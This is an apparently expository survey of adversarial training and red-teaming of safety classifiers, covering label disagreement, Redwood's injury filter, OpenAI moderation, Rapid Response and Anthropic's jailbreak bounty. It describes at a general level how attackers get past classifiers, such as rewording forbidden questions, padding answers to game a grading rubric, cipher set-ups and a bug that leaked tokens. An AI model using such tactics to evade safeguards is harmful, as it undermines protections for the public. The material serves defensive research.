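3. The developer mixes everything collected so far into the next training set: $D_{t+1} = \text{mix}(D_0, \bar{D}_0, \dots, \bar{D}_t)$.

The assumptions are generous: data is unlimited, attackers find every error, every label is correct and a perfect classifier exists. Only training is imperfect. It reduces the error rate on the current mixture to some small $\epsilon$, but not necessarily to zero. A failure under these conditions is especially worrying for real projects, where attackers miss some errors.

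After the last round, the classifiers from all the rounds vote on each message. Real projects usually deploy only the latest classifier, for which the theory gives a weaker guarantee. Ordinary data makes up only a third of the third classifier's training mixture, so that classifier can have an error rate of up to $3\epsilon$ on ordinary messages and still meet its overall target of $\epsilon$. This permitted error rate grows with each round. This is a form of forgetting, since the latest classifier can get easy cases wrong that earlier ones got right.

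The vote does much better at first. A vote of three classifiers is wrong only if at least two of them are. The first classifier's errors fill half of the second one's training mixture, so the second can repeat at most a share $2\epsilon$ of them. The third can repeat at most $3\epsilon$ of the errors of each earlier classifier. If the ordinary data is representative, the first two classifiers have error rates of at most $\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$, and adding up the three possible pairs gives

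$$\epsilon \cdot 2\epsilon + \epsilon \cdot 3\epsilon + 2\epsilon \cdot 3\epsilon = 11\epsilon^2$$

For an $\epsilon$ of 1%, the vote is wrong at most 0.11% of the time. If the ordinary data isn't representative, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the mismatch.

After that, progress may stop. Shirali and colleagues proved that for any number of rounds from three up, and however the developer weights them, there are cases in which the vote's error rate never falls below $\epsilon^2/8$. Their count includes the round of training before any attack, so progress can stall after only two rounds of attacks.

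### How progress can stall

Their proof builds such a case, which can be illustrated with 800 equally common messages and training that stops once the error rate on the mixture is 10% or lower.

The first classifier gets messages 1 to 20 wrong. The attackers report all 20, and the developer trains a second classifier on an equal mix of the original messages and the reported errors. The second classifier gets message 1 wrong again, along with messages 21 to 39. Its error rate is 20/800 = 2.5% on the original messages and 1/20 = 5% on the reported errors, for an average of 3.75%. That is well below the 10% target, so the developer doesn't have to correct the error on message 1. The third classifier gets message 1 and messages 40 to 58 wrong, and it also meets the target.

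A vote of the three classifiers now corrects every mistake except message 1. That leaves one error in 800, or 0.125%, which equals $\epsilon^2/8$ and is far below 2.5%. But 17 more classifiers can follow the same pattern, each wrong about message 1 and 19 fresh messages, and the vote never improves again. After 20 classifiers, earlier ones can be reused without breaking the rules. The attackers report message 1 every time, but it is always only one of 20 errors.

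A developer who noticed message 1 recurring could give it extra weight and avoid this problem. The model rules this out because it weights whole rounds, not individual messages. In an appendix, Shirali and colleagues consider a method of this kind. In theory it drives the error rate to zero, but they judged it impractical because it requires calculations over every possible message. In a real project, the recurring error would also be harder to notice, because it would be a whole type of message, worded differently each time.

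The proof shows that a bad sequence can occur, but not how often. To find out, the researchers simulated the process on small image and inference models, with software in place of human attackers. They kept only examples that a previous model of the same design had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. Over 100 runs on images and 50 on inference, the average error of the vote levelled off above zero. Runs tended to end worse when the early classifiers shared the vote's mistakes, as in the 800-message case. This correlation was 0.46 for images and 0.68 for inference, while the vote's early error rate hardly predicted its final one.

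This supports the explanation, though only for small models and software attackers. It also fits the pattern in the hate speech rounds, where the second round brought nearly all the improvement on later tests. But tired annotators and disputed labels could also have produced that pattern.

Wallace's model kept improving long after the third round, which is consistent with the theory because the theory describes problems that can occur but don't have to. The theory also assumes that attackers find every error in each round, whereas Wallace's workers wrote 55 statements per paragraph. Their 20 rounds may not have found as many of the model's errors as a single round in the theory.

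### A more elaborate design

Shirali and colleagues also found a way past the limit. The developer runs the three-classifier process, has people attack the resulting vote, and uses those errors to start a second set of three classifiers and then a third. A vote among the three sets' results gives the final label. The error rate is then guaranteed to be at most $543\epsilon^3$ if the ordinary data is representative, but in the worst case it can't fall below $\epsilon^3/2$. The researchers had hoped a second layer would square the error again, giving $\epsilon^4$.

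| Error rate $\epsilon$ in training | Guarantee, three classifiers | Guarantee, nine classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 54% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.054% |
| 0.1% | 0.0011% | 0.00005% |

With an $\epsilon$ of 10%, both guarantees are worse than that of a single classifier. At 1%, training nine classifiers instead of three only halves the guaranteed limit, and the extra work helps much only when the classifiers are already very accurate. The proof may well overstate the constants 11 and 543, so real results could be better. The nine classifiers also have to be trained one after another, because separate teams working in parallel might report the same weaknesses. The researchers thought anything deeper would probably be too complicated to run.

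### When the labels are in doubt

All these results assume that every message has a correct label. Shirali and colleagues also considered the case where a share $\delta$ of messages have labels no better than coin flips. No classifier can get more than half of those messages right, so they keep appearing among the errors.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 messages, of which 500 are disputed and have labels no better than coin flips. The classifier gets 100 of the clear messages and about 250 of the disputed ones wrong. If attackers return all 350 errors, 71% of them are disputed messages. When the developer mixes these errors half-and-half with the original data, disputed messages make up about 38% of the next training set, up from 5%. Much of the classifier's training is then on labels it can't learn, and it may get worse at the clear cases. The number of rounds this lasts is roughly proportional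 to $\delta/\epsilon$, so better training prolongs the problem.

The obvious defence is to have other people check the labels and to discard messages on which they disagree, as the Adversarial NLI and Wallace teams did. This is harmless when people disagree through carelessness, because the filter is removing mistakes, but it can also remove borderline messages that really can be read in two ways.

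Yixin Nie, who had led the work on Adversarial NLI, studied this with two colleagues in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020). They collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 examples from existing inference datasets. About two thirds came from SNLI and MultiNLI, where only three of the five original labellers had agreed on them. The rest came from a task of choosing the likelier of two explanations. To rule out carelessness, the team gave applicants an entry test, included easy questions with known answers and blocked anyone who got too many of them wrong.

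Some of the old labels resulted from asking so few people. Three of the original five labellers thought that a woman wearing headphones was definitely listening to music, but 93 of the new 100 thought this uncertain. The most popular label changed for 25% of the re-examined SNLI examples and 32% of the MultiNLI ones. Other disagreements remained with 100 labels. Given a passage about a person gliding with a huge parachute, 50 people thought it followed that the person was falling to safety, and 50 thought it didn't.

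Models were right about 90% of the time on the examples people agreed on most and about 50% of the time on those they agreed on least. Most of the errors the best models shared were on examples that divided people. In a sample of examples, a second group of 100 people chose a different majority label from the first group on 6% of those from SNLI and 14% of those from MultiNLI. A model that doesn't match the official label on such examples hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Nie and colleagues questioned whether trying to improve accuracy on them is useful, and suggested comparing a model's probabilities with the spread of human opinion.

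### What an agreement filter removes

The effect of a filter can be calculated. Suppose a share $p$ of people would give a statement a certain label, and the checkers decide independently. Under the rule that Wallace's team used, the statement survives with that label with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^4(1-p)$$

The first term covers three checkers who all choose the label, and the second covers a two-to-one split followed by two more votes for it.

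| People who choose the commoner label | Statement survives | Survivor has the less common label |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 77% | 1.5% |
| 70% | 60% | 7% |
| 60% | 48% | 23% |
| 50% | 44% | 50% |

The filter keeps nearly all the clear statements and discards more than half of those that split people evenly. The evenly split ones that remain get their labels by chance, and nothing in the finished dataset distinguishes them from clear cases. In the example with 350 errors, the filter would confirm all 100 clear errors and about 55 of the 250 disputed ones, reducing the disputed share from about 71% to about 35%.

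When checkers can't agree on a message, it is left out of both the training set and the test set, and it doesn't count as a validated error. A safety classifier can therefore allow or block all such messages without changing any published score. Further rounds don't help, because each one discards these messages too. Wallace's discard rates suggest that attackers lose more of their messages this way, because they look for ones near the decision boundary.

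Recent work on safety labels finds the same concentration of disagreement. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabeled prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.55 out of a possible 1, and was highest on prompts that were completely safe or completely harmful. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents' awareness of risk, filtered out four samples because the situation was ambiguous and another four because more than one label was defensible.

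Developers can keep disputed examples. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people chose whether a system should allow, warn, review or refuse. They agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 cases, and an adjudicator decided the rest. This keeps the borderline cases, but their labels depend on the adjudicator's judgement. There is also evidence that disputed examples are worth training on. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that offensive-language classifiers learned something useful from tweets with low annotator agreement, and the combined human labels in *Paved with True Intents* were better training data than the original ones.

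Labelling everything 100 times would be far too expensive. Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues in *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that a benchmark should use just one label per example when labellers are unreliable. That makes sense for ranking models, where random mistakes tend to average out, but a single label can't show which messages are disputed.

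The right response also depends on why labellers disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes between misapplied instructions, unclear policies and differing values. Better training can fix misapplied instructions, and a clearer policy can settle some of the other disputes. Part of the disagreement that Nie's team found came from unclear instructions. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that in nearly half of a sample of those examples, it was unclear whether the passage and the statement referred to the same thing, and the instructions didn't specify what to assume.

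Differences in values are harder to deal with. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental health experts disagreed about the safety of AI answers because they held different clinical philosophies, and it argues that averaging their scores can't resolve this. Somebody has to decide which view the classifier should follow before it can learn from another round of attacks using such messages.

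## Paid attackers and the search for rare failures, 2022–2024

Most of the early rounds aimed to raise a classifier's average accuracy. High average accuracy isn't enough when a single failure could be disastrous, because a classifier that is right 99.99% of the time can still let through a message that leads to disaster. From 2022, some researchers used human attackers to look for failures so rare that a random sample would contain few or none.

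### Why researchers timed the attackers

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran into this problem with its filter for injuries in stories. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that about 3 in 100,000 of the sentences their starting filter let through contained an injury, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 7. To have an 80% chance of detecting from random samples that adversarial training had halved this rate, they would have had to check about 1.6 million sentences from each version of the filter. They had people label 100,033, and the versions they compared missed two or three injuries each.

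Attackers find failures much faster because they don't search at random. If they work for $H$ hours in total and other people confirm $k$ of the failures they find, then

$$\text{time per failure} = \frac{H}{k}$$

At an average of 26 minutes per failure, attackers need about 22 hours to find fifty. If the failures are found independently, fifty are enough to estimate the average time to within about 28%. A few days of paid work can therefore show whether failures have become twice as hard to find, while random sampling would not detect it if the failure rate fell by half.

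Time per failure doesn't measure how often the filter fails in ordinary use. An attacker who finds one trick can repeat it, and a mild failure counts as much as a serious one. Organizers of later jailbreak bounties also reported hours of effort.

### The injury filter

The filter took three sentences of a story and a fourth written by a language model, and classified whether the fourth introduced an injury. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or cut, and illness and death also counted. The team chose this task because people without special training could recognise a failure.

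The first version trained on 166,210 passages based on fan fiction, about a tenth of them injurious. Three rounds of attacks followed:

| Round | Source of the attacks | Training examples | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors wrote passages by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| 2 | GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten passages | 12,514 | 21% |
| 3 | Contractors rewrote injurious passages with a software aid | 4,904 | 62% |

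Contractors could submit a passage once the classifier's injury score fell below 5%. The software aid highlighted the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the aid listed plausible replacements, starting with those that would lower the score most. After each round, the researchers removed as many ordinary passages from the training set as they added attacks, so a larger training set can't explain the results.

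The contractors then attacked the finished classifiers, which now used much stricter thresholds of around 0.2%. The table gives the average time per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the software aid | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without it | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Three rounds of adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to beat the classifier, both with and without the software aid. But contractors with the aid beat the final classifier in 26 minutes, only six minutes more than contractors without it had needed against the original, so the aid cancelled most of the gain from training.

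The researchers also tested each classifier on the attacks that had fooled the others. Later classifiers missed fewer of these, so the training gave some protection against attacks on other models. Attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that most of its remaining weaknesses were old ones that training had failed to remove.

Three rounds of attacks had made failures harder to find on purpose. On ordinary stories, the estimated failure rate went from 3.0 to 2.2 in 100,000, but the difference was well within the margin of error, so it was unclear whether accidental failures had become rarer.

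Many of the contractors' successes were also borderline. One researcher rated the severity of ten attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier they had got past. The worst attack on the original classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst on the final one only implied that a character's father had died earlier. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the attacks in the final test, compared with 0.4% of ordinary passages. The remaining failures were not all borderline, however. After about an hour with the same software, a member of the research team found a passage that got past the filter even though a character unambiguously dies in it. The contractors had apparently not been looking for failures of that kind.

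### The team's second thoughts

A few months after the paper appeared, its first author, Daniel Ziegler, published a more cautious account, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, under his username (dmz, 2022). He wrote that the team had wanted a system that never produced text describing an injury, as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short. He also regretted the overly positive tone of the project's first announcement.

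A follow-up check showed that the final classifier had barely learned from the attacks. At a threshold of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of a held-back set of software-aided attacks as harmless, although people had labelled about two thirds of the set injurious. Training had raised the scores of such passages only slightly, enough for many to exceed a threshold of 0.2%. The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising signs of text written with the software aid, which would not necessarily improve its performance on other text.

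dmz blamed several of the team's own choices. The instructions told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious, so they naturally wrote borderline cases. The team had also retrained the classifier only once while collecting the software-aided attacks, which let contractors reuse simple tactics. He recommended rewarding the most blatant failures and retraining after many small batches, much as Wallace's team had done after every 550 statements. A larger model might also have learned more from the roughly 6,000 human-written attacks. Because of these flaws, he didn't think the project had shown that adversarial training can't produce a reliable filter.

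### Rare harms in live traffic

OpenAI's moderation classifier had to recognise sexual, hateful, violent and harassing text and text about self-harm, but some of these were rare in users' prompts. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported self-harm in 0.04% of a sample of prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. At that rate, labelling 10,000 random prompts would turn up about two hateful threats, far too few to train on.

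The team used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the messages that people label next. Each batch combined a random sample, messages the classifier scored as probably harmful, and messages it was least sure about, with scores near 0.5. Labellers followed detailed instructions, which the researchers revised in regular meetings about borderline cases.

To test the method, the researchers first trained two classifiers on the same 6,000 public examples, then added about 2,000 messages from live traffic in each of three rounds. They chose the messages by active learning for one classifier and at random for the other. About 40% of the actively chosen messages broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Active learning found hateful threats 22 times as often as random selection did. The classifier trained on the actively chosen messages also improved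 more in every category.

This is cheaper than paying attackers to invent messages, and the examples come from real users. But if the classifier gives a harmful message a score near zero, only the random part of the batch can include it, and random sampling will hardly ever pick a message from a category that makes up 0.017% of traffic. Human attackers are useful here because they can look for messages that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

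OpenAI's staff attacked each new version before its release. The paper describes two weaknesses they found this way, both cases of over-refusal. The classifier gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets. It also gave high scores to text containing words such as "black", even when the writer expressed hatred of black cats rather than black people.

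The OpenAI team found similar problems by using software to delete words from training examples for as long as the classifier still scored them above 0.8. This shortened the examples from an average of 722 characters to 16 and showed what the classifier was relying on. About 97% of the remaining fragments seemed harmful, but some were punctuation marks or long stretches of text that the classifier had apparently memorised. It had also learned to treat the harmless phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. Those examples came from HateCheck, which Röttger's team had built to test classifiers for this sort of shortcut, but OpenAI had used it for training.

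To correct such mistakes, Markov and colleagues wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. Like the paired edits in the hate speech rounds, these examples show that neither the group nor the insult alone makes a sentence hateful. The next table shows how such synthetic examples affected performance on live traffic. Each score is the precision averaged over levels of recall, and 1 is perfect.

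| Training data | Hate | Hateful threats | Self-harm | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.393 | 0.063 | 0.165 |
| Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.570 | 0.086 | 0.093 |
| Plus 60,000 labelled messages from live traffic | 0.843 | 0.851 | 0.621 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples helped with hate, the problem the templates addressed, but did little for self-harm and made the classifier worse at detecting graphic violence. Real messages improved the classifier more in all four categories. The test favored them because its messages also came from live traffic, but that is the text the classifier has to handle. None of the main experiments measured what the human attacks contributed on their own. The corrections were incomplete, and the word "gay" could still raise a message's hate score.

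### Volunteers against image generators

Redwood and OpenAI each relied on a small group of attackers. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2023), a public contest on the Dynabench platform, invited anyone to attack text-to-image generators. Participants looked for prompts that seemed harmless but produced an unsafe image, such as prompts naming a harmless substance that looks like blood. The organisers kept the generators fixed and asked participants to supply the data, so nobody retrained a filter between rounds.

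According to *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024), 214 people tried at least one prompt in the first round, from July to October 2023, and 88 made submissions. They competed for places on a leaderboard and a chance to publish at a workshop. Each prompt went to several image generators, and participants picked an unsafe image from up to 12 results. Five professional raters then judged each of the 1,518 submissions. Participants earned more points when more raters considered the prompt safe and the image unsafe, with a bonus for variety. Even so, one person tried about 7,000 prompts and supplied more than a third of the submissions.

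The organisers compared the raters' judgements with those of a set of commercial safety classifiers:

| | Raters called it unsafe | Classifiers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 48% | 69% of the unsafe ones |
| Images | 71% | 14% of the unsafe ones |

The first row probably makes the text classifiers look worse than they were. Raters judged each prompt after seeing the image it produced, while the classifiers had only the text.

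The image classifiers caught more than 99% of the sexual images but missed 41% of the violent ones. An overall error rate would have hidden this weakness on violence, especially since sexual images made up more than half of the submissions. The free safety checker supplied with Stable Diffusion, one of the image generators, missed 60% of all unsafe images, partly because it was designed mainly to detect sexual content.

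A majority vote would have discarded almost all the reports of stereotypes or bias. Participants reported these in 407 images, but at least three of the five raters agreed about only 3 of them. Quaye and colleagues think people's backgrounds strongly affect what they see as a stereotype, and acknowledge that their raters were probably less diverse than the participants. Some reports may also have been mistaken. In either case, a filter trained only on the confirmed examples would learn almost nothing about stereotypes.

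No comparison between rounds appears to have been published, so it is hard to say how what participants found changed in later rounds. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) used the results of four rounds, which contained 6,105 prompts. Only 3,748 of these (61%) were distinct, compared with 82% in the first round. Participants may have been running out of ideas, but they could also submit the same prompt several times with different images.

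The combined data had eight times as many sexual examples as hateful ones. In the first round the ratio was 23 to 1 by the participants' own labels, but 7 to 1 if an image counts towards a category whenever at least one rater put it there. Whether the later rounds found relatively more hate therefore depends on which first-round count is used. The mix of participants may also have changed. Nobody in Africa had submitted prompts in the first round, so the organisers started a campaign in sub-Saharan Africa for the second.

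### Retraining after a single example

Attackers may always find something that a fixed classifier misses. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed accepting this and retraining the classifier as soon as a new attack appears. They tested the idea with six known jailbreak strategies, using software in place of human attackers. They used Meta's Llama Guard 2 to screen inputs to three language models.

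The researchers assumed that the developer had seen just one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of that example, each making a different harmful request. This step only multiplied known attacks, unlike automated red-teaming, which uses software to look for new ones. The researchers retrained the classifier on the imitations and an equal number of harmless messages, and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training messages the same.

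They measured the reduction in successful attacks:

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{success rate after retraining}}{\text{success rate before}}$$

The reduction was 99.6% for new attacks that used the same strategies, and 93.6% for variants of those strategies that the classifier had not been trained on. A variant might put the request in a different code or a different kind of document.

These reductions left the same strategy with 0.4% of its original success rate and variants with 6.4%, which is 16 times as much. If one in five attempts had worked before, about one in 1,250 would still work with the same strategy and about one in 80 with a variant. An attacker who can keep trying would soon succeed with the variants.

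The test requests differed from those in training, so the classifier had learned to recognise the disguise rather than just memorising forbidden topics, and it did less well when the disguise changed. Another defence, a list of text patterns to block, involves no understanding of harm. With one example per strategy, the list still reduced the success of same-strategy attacks more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its effect on variants than the retrained classifier did. A good score on familiar strategies is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned the intended category.

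The 93.6% is better evidence, but it still doesn't fully measure boundary generalization. All the attacks asked for something clearly harmful, and the harmless messages came from ordinary chatbot conversations, filtered to remove inappropriate content. A classifier that blocked every message in code could do well on both, even though some people write harmless messages in code. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed harmless requests in the same disguises as the attacks. Refusals of ordinary messages rose only slightly, but Peng and colleagues point out that the classifier had probably never trained on such conversations before, which may have helped keep the number down.

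Most of the improvement depended on the imitations. When the researchers retrained the classifier on copies of the single observed example, 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over familiar strategies and variants. With 1,000 attempts at imitation per strategy, that fell to about 1.3%. One human discovery can thus improve a classifier much more if software first expands it into a varied training set. This is consistent with what Bartolo's team had found for reading comprehension.

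The approach has limits that more imitations can't remove. The developer has to notice that an attack has succeeded, and attackers who know how the system responds may design attacks that are hard to imitate. Most importantly, an attack has to succeed before the classifier can learn from it. That may be tolerable if each success does little harm, but not if one answer is enough to cause a disaster. Peng and colleagues suggested bounties as one way for developers to learn about new attacks before someone uses them to do harm.

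## The first jailbreak bounties against Anthropic's classifiers, 2024–2025

Anthropic had announced a bounty of this kind in August 2024, in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safeguard it had not yet released, a pair of safety classifiers trained largely on text written by language models. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company then had a formal way of paying outsiders for safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

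### From a written list to a classifier

Developers in the earlier rounds trained on messages that people had written or labelled. Sharma and colleagues began with the constitution, two lists in plain English of what to block and what to allow. Their published example concerns chemical weapons. Its forbidden list runs from acquiring materials through production to delivery, and includes getting round export controls. Its permitted list is much longer and has three groups:

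- harmless chemistry, such as the chemistry of cooking
- harmless topics outside chemistry, such as study techniques
- harmful topics outside chemistry, such as making a fake ID

Fake IDs are on the permitted list because this classifier covers only one kind of harm, and Claude's own refusal training has to handle the rest. Some permitted entries use wording from the forbidden list, such as purifying natural gas or developing release systems for a computer program. Like the paired edits in the hate speech rounds, these entries make it harder for the classifier to succeed by blocking every mention of purification.

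The team turned the lists into training data in four steps:

1. A version of Claude without training to refuse, called a helpful-only model, wrote questions on every topic and then harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removed any accidental refusals.
2. Software translated and paraphrased these texts, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks and combined such changes. This step is called augmentation, and it keeps each text's meaning and label.
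3. A helpful-only model read descriptions of known jailbreaks and invented new ones.
4. The researchers added a pool of ordinary harmless text.

Many of the invented jailbreaks drew answers that had little to do with the forbidden question, and training on those jailbreaks made the classifiers worse. The team therefore kept only attacks whose answers overlapped with an unguarded model's answers to the same questions asked directly. Together with a nearly equal number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, added for balance, these attacks generally made up less than 2% of the training data.

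The input classifier reads everything the user has sent and gives a single verdict. The researchers also trained it to block any attempt to set up a code with the model, because a coded answer could get past the output classifier. This rule applies whatever the code conceals, so the classifier is meant to block even a user who wants to practise a cipher for fun. More training data would not remove this over-refusal, because it is deliberate.

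The output classifier has to judge an answer that isn't finished. Suppose the answer has $T$ tokens, $y$ is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and $p_k$ is the classifier's estimate after token $k$ that $y$ will be 1. Training penalises the gap between $p_k$ and $y$ at every position:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{cross-entropy}(y,\, p_k)$$

(The full formula also includes a term for predicting the next token, which keeps training stable.) Even the innocent first sentence of a harmful answer is labeled "harmful", so the classifier learns to predict whether a text will become harmful.

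In use, the highest score so far decides the outcome, since the system can't take back a decision to stop. Training on that maximum alone is unstable, because only the highest-scoring token gets corrected. The researchers blended the two. If $s_k$ is the score at token $k$, then

$$p_k = (1-\omega)\, s_k + \omega \max_{j \le k} s_j$$

where $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. In a test of a later version on about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the output classifier stopped 117 answers too late, after harmful information had already got out.

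### Why a bounty also tests the list

An attack can get past a classifier built this way for at least three reasons. The list may not mention the topic. The list may cover the topic, but none of the generated examples may resemble the attack. Or the classifier may have failed to learn from many similar examples. The bounty report looks the same in all three cases, but each needs a different fix.

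In the earlier rounds, developers added the attack itself to the training data. Sharma's team could instead change a rule in the constitution and generate thousands of new examples from it, which is much faster than hiring people to write them. But if a rule draws the boundary in the wrong place, the error goes into every example that depends on it, and a test set generated from the same constitution won't reveal the problem. Outside attackers might expose it, because they work from their own ideas about what the system should refuse.

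Sharma's team found that training on examples generated from the permitted list made the classifiers over 40% more robust than training without them, even when the pool of ordinary harmless text was kept. These harmless examples help catch attacks because a classifier that can't reliably tell harmless chemistry from dangerous chemistry needs a higher threshold to stay within the team's limits on false alarms, and so lets more attacks through.

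The updated classifiers, built with an expanded permitted list, still handled difficult chemistry badly. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On real users' chemistry conversations, they blocked 3.4% that Claude itself would have answered, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The researchers attribute the errors to the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry, and larger classifiers did make fewer of them. The permitted list may also have contributed, because most of its chemistry entries concern everyday, industrial or school-level subjects. These chemistry figures reveal more about the decision boundary than the small rise in refusals on general traffic does.

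Anthropic has since repaired the biology classifier on its Claude Fable 5 model, mainly by rewriting the classifier's list. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes several weeks of work in 2026 to "carve out benign uses in detail", with advice from experts inside and outside the company. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that the change cut diversions of biology requests to another model by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. Some remaining diversions, such as those for virology and toxicology, are deliberate, but Anthropic concedes that others are still mistakes.

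### Ten questions and 183 attackers

About 800 people applied to the 2024 bounty, which Anthropic ran through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. Claude 3 Opus scored most applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people. Of these, 183 counted as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Most of those invited had tried to jailbreak language models before.

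Participants had two months to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic gave them an outline of how the system worked. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered. After a first submission, participants generally learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once. A real attacker without expertise would not get this feedback and couldn't tell a correct answer from a merely plausible one.

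Anthropic received 113 reports and excluded 28, mostly because they were not applicable or attacked the wrong subject. None of the other 85 contained answers to all ten questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's, though nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required the same detail as an unguarded model's, no report contained more than five answers, and no participant got more than six even across all their reports. The programme paid out $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes.

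One report at first appeared to answer every question. The team traced this to a bug in the software around the classifiers that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers didn't count this as a failure of the classifiers, which is fair if the aim is to measure the classifiers, but an attacker would still have got the information.

Success varied greatly by question. More than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question that was detailed enough to pass, but only four contained one for the hardest. At most four reports could therefore have answered all ten, so the headline result depends largely on the hardest questions. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

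### How much detail is too much

To grade the answers, the researchers had a helpful-only model answer each question five times. A language model listed the key topics in each answer and merged the five lists into a single rubric. Let $\alpha$ be the average number of rubric topics that an unguarded answer covered. A submitted answer passed if

$$\text{topics covered} \ge \lceil \alpha / 2 \rceil$$

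"Half the detail" therefore means half of what an unguarded model usually provides, which is less than half of the rubric because unguarded answers covered about two thirds of the topics on average. On a rubric with 12 topics, an unguarded answer would cover about eight, so a submission that covered four would pass.

The best reports mostly exploited this grading. Participants reworded a forbidden question as a harmless one about a related process, or asked for very long answers that were likely to touch on many topics. The researchers print two answers to the same question, both of which they judged to be of little use to an attacker. One is a general account of laboratory technique and covered 5 of the 12 topics. The other describes how to make a harmless product and covered 8. An unguarded model's answer covered 10.

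The grader's instructions made this easier because they gave credit for key phrases even when these were buried in irrelevant text. This rule was meant to stop people from hiding harmful answers from the grader, but it also rewards an answer that mentions many technical terms to no purpose. The bounty lacked a final step that the researchers added for later automated tests, in which a language model judged whether the text really answered the question. They found that this step reduced the number of harmless answers marked as harmful.

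Sharma's team concluded that the grading was the weakest part of the system and that participants had targeted it. If so, the counts of successful answers are too high and understate how well the classifiers worked. But it would mean that participants spent part of their time learning to satisfy a rubric, and the bounty doesn't show how far someone who wanted a working weapon would have got by spending that time differently. Participants had no financial reason to improve an answer once it had half the detail. The rubric can also miss harmful answers, because a short answer could leave out most of the topics and still supply the one fact an attacker lacked.

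### Do partial answers matter?

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, said on the day the paper appeared that he was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on a few of the questions would still reveal "concerning gaps" (Willison, 2025).

Sharma and colleagues had argued that the main danger comes from people without expertise, who need reliable help with nearly every step of a long process. To illustrate this, they modelled a weapon as a chain of steps that must all succeed. They assumed that a step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. An attacker as good as the bounty's best participant gets full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest, so the average chance of success per step is

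$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

The researchers estimate that by lowering the chance of success at each step from 0.95 to 0.77, the classifiers make success over 50 steps about 100,000 times less likely. But over five steps, the chance only falls from 77% to 27%. The argument for ignoring partial jailbreaks therefore depends on how many steps the attacker can't manage alone, and is weakest for a trained chemist who is stuck on one. The researchers also acknowledge that their model allows only one attempt per step, while real people can ask again when something goes wrong.

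### Where "over 3,000 hours" comes from

Nobody recorded how long the participants worked. The researchers estimated it from the times of their queries by dividing the calendar into equal intervals and counting a participant as busy for the whole of any interval in which they sent at least one query. If $d$ is the length of an interval and $n_i$ is the number of intervals in which participant $i$ was active, then

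$$\text{total hours} = d \sum_i n_i$$

If $d$ were 15 minutes, for instance, someone who sent queries in eight different intervals would count as having worked for two hours.

The result depends entirely on $d$. To choose it, the researchers paid 69 participants $50 each to report their hours partway through the programme, promising that the payment didn't depend on the answer. They then picked the $d$ that best reproduced the reported total. This gave 4,720 hours for the whole programme, or about 26 for each active participant.

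The 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and "over 3,000" refers to its lower end. The researchers widened the interval because their first attempt was too narrow. They repeatedly fitted $d$ to 45 of the survey answers and predicted the total for the other 24. Intervals with a nominal coverage of 99.9% contained the true total only 90% of the time, so the researchers used the 99.9% interval as their 90% interval. This corrects for random error, but not for a general tendency to exaggerate. If participants overstated their hours by a third, the estimate is also too high by a third.

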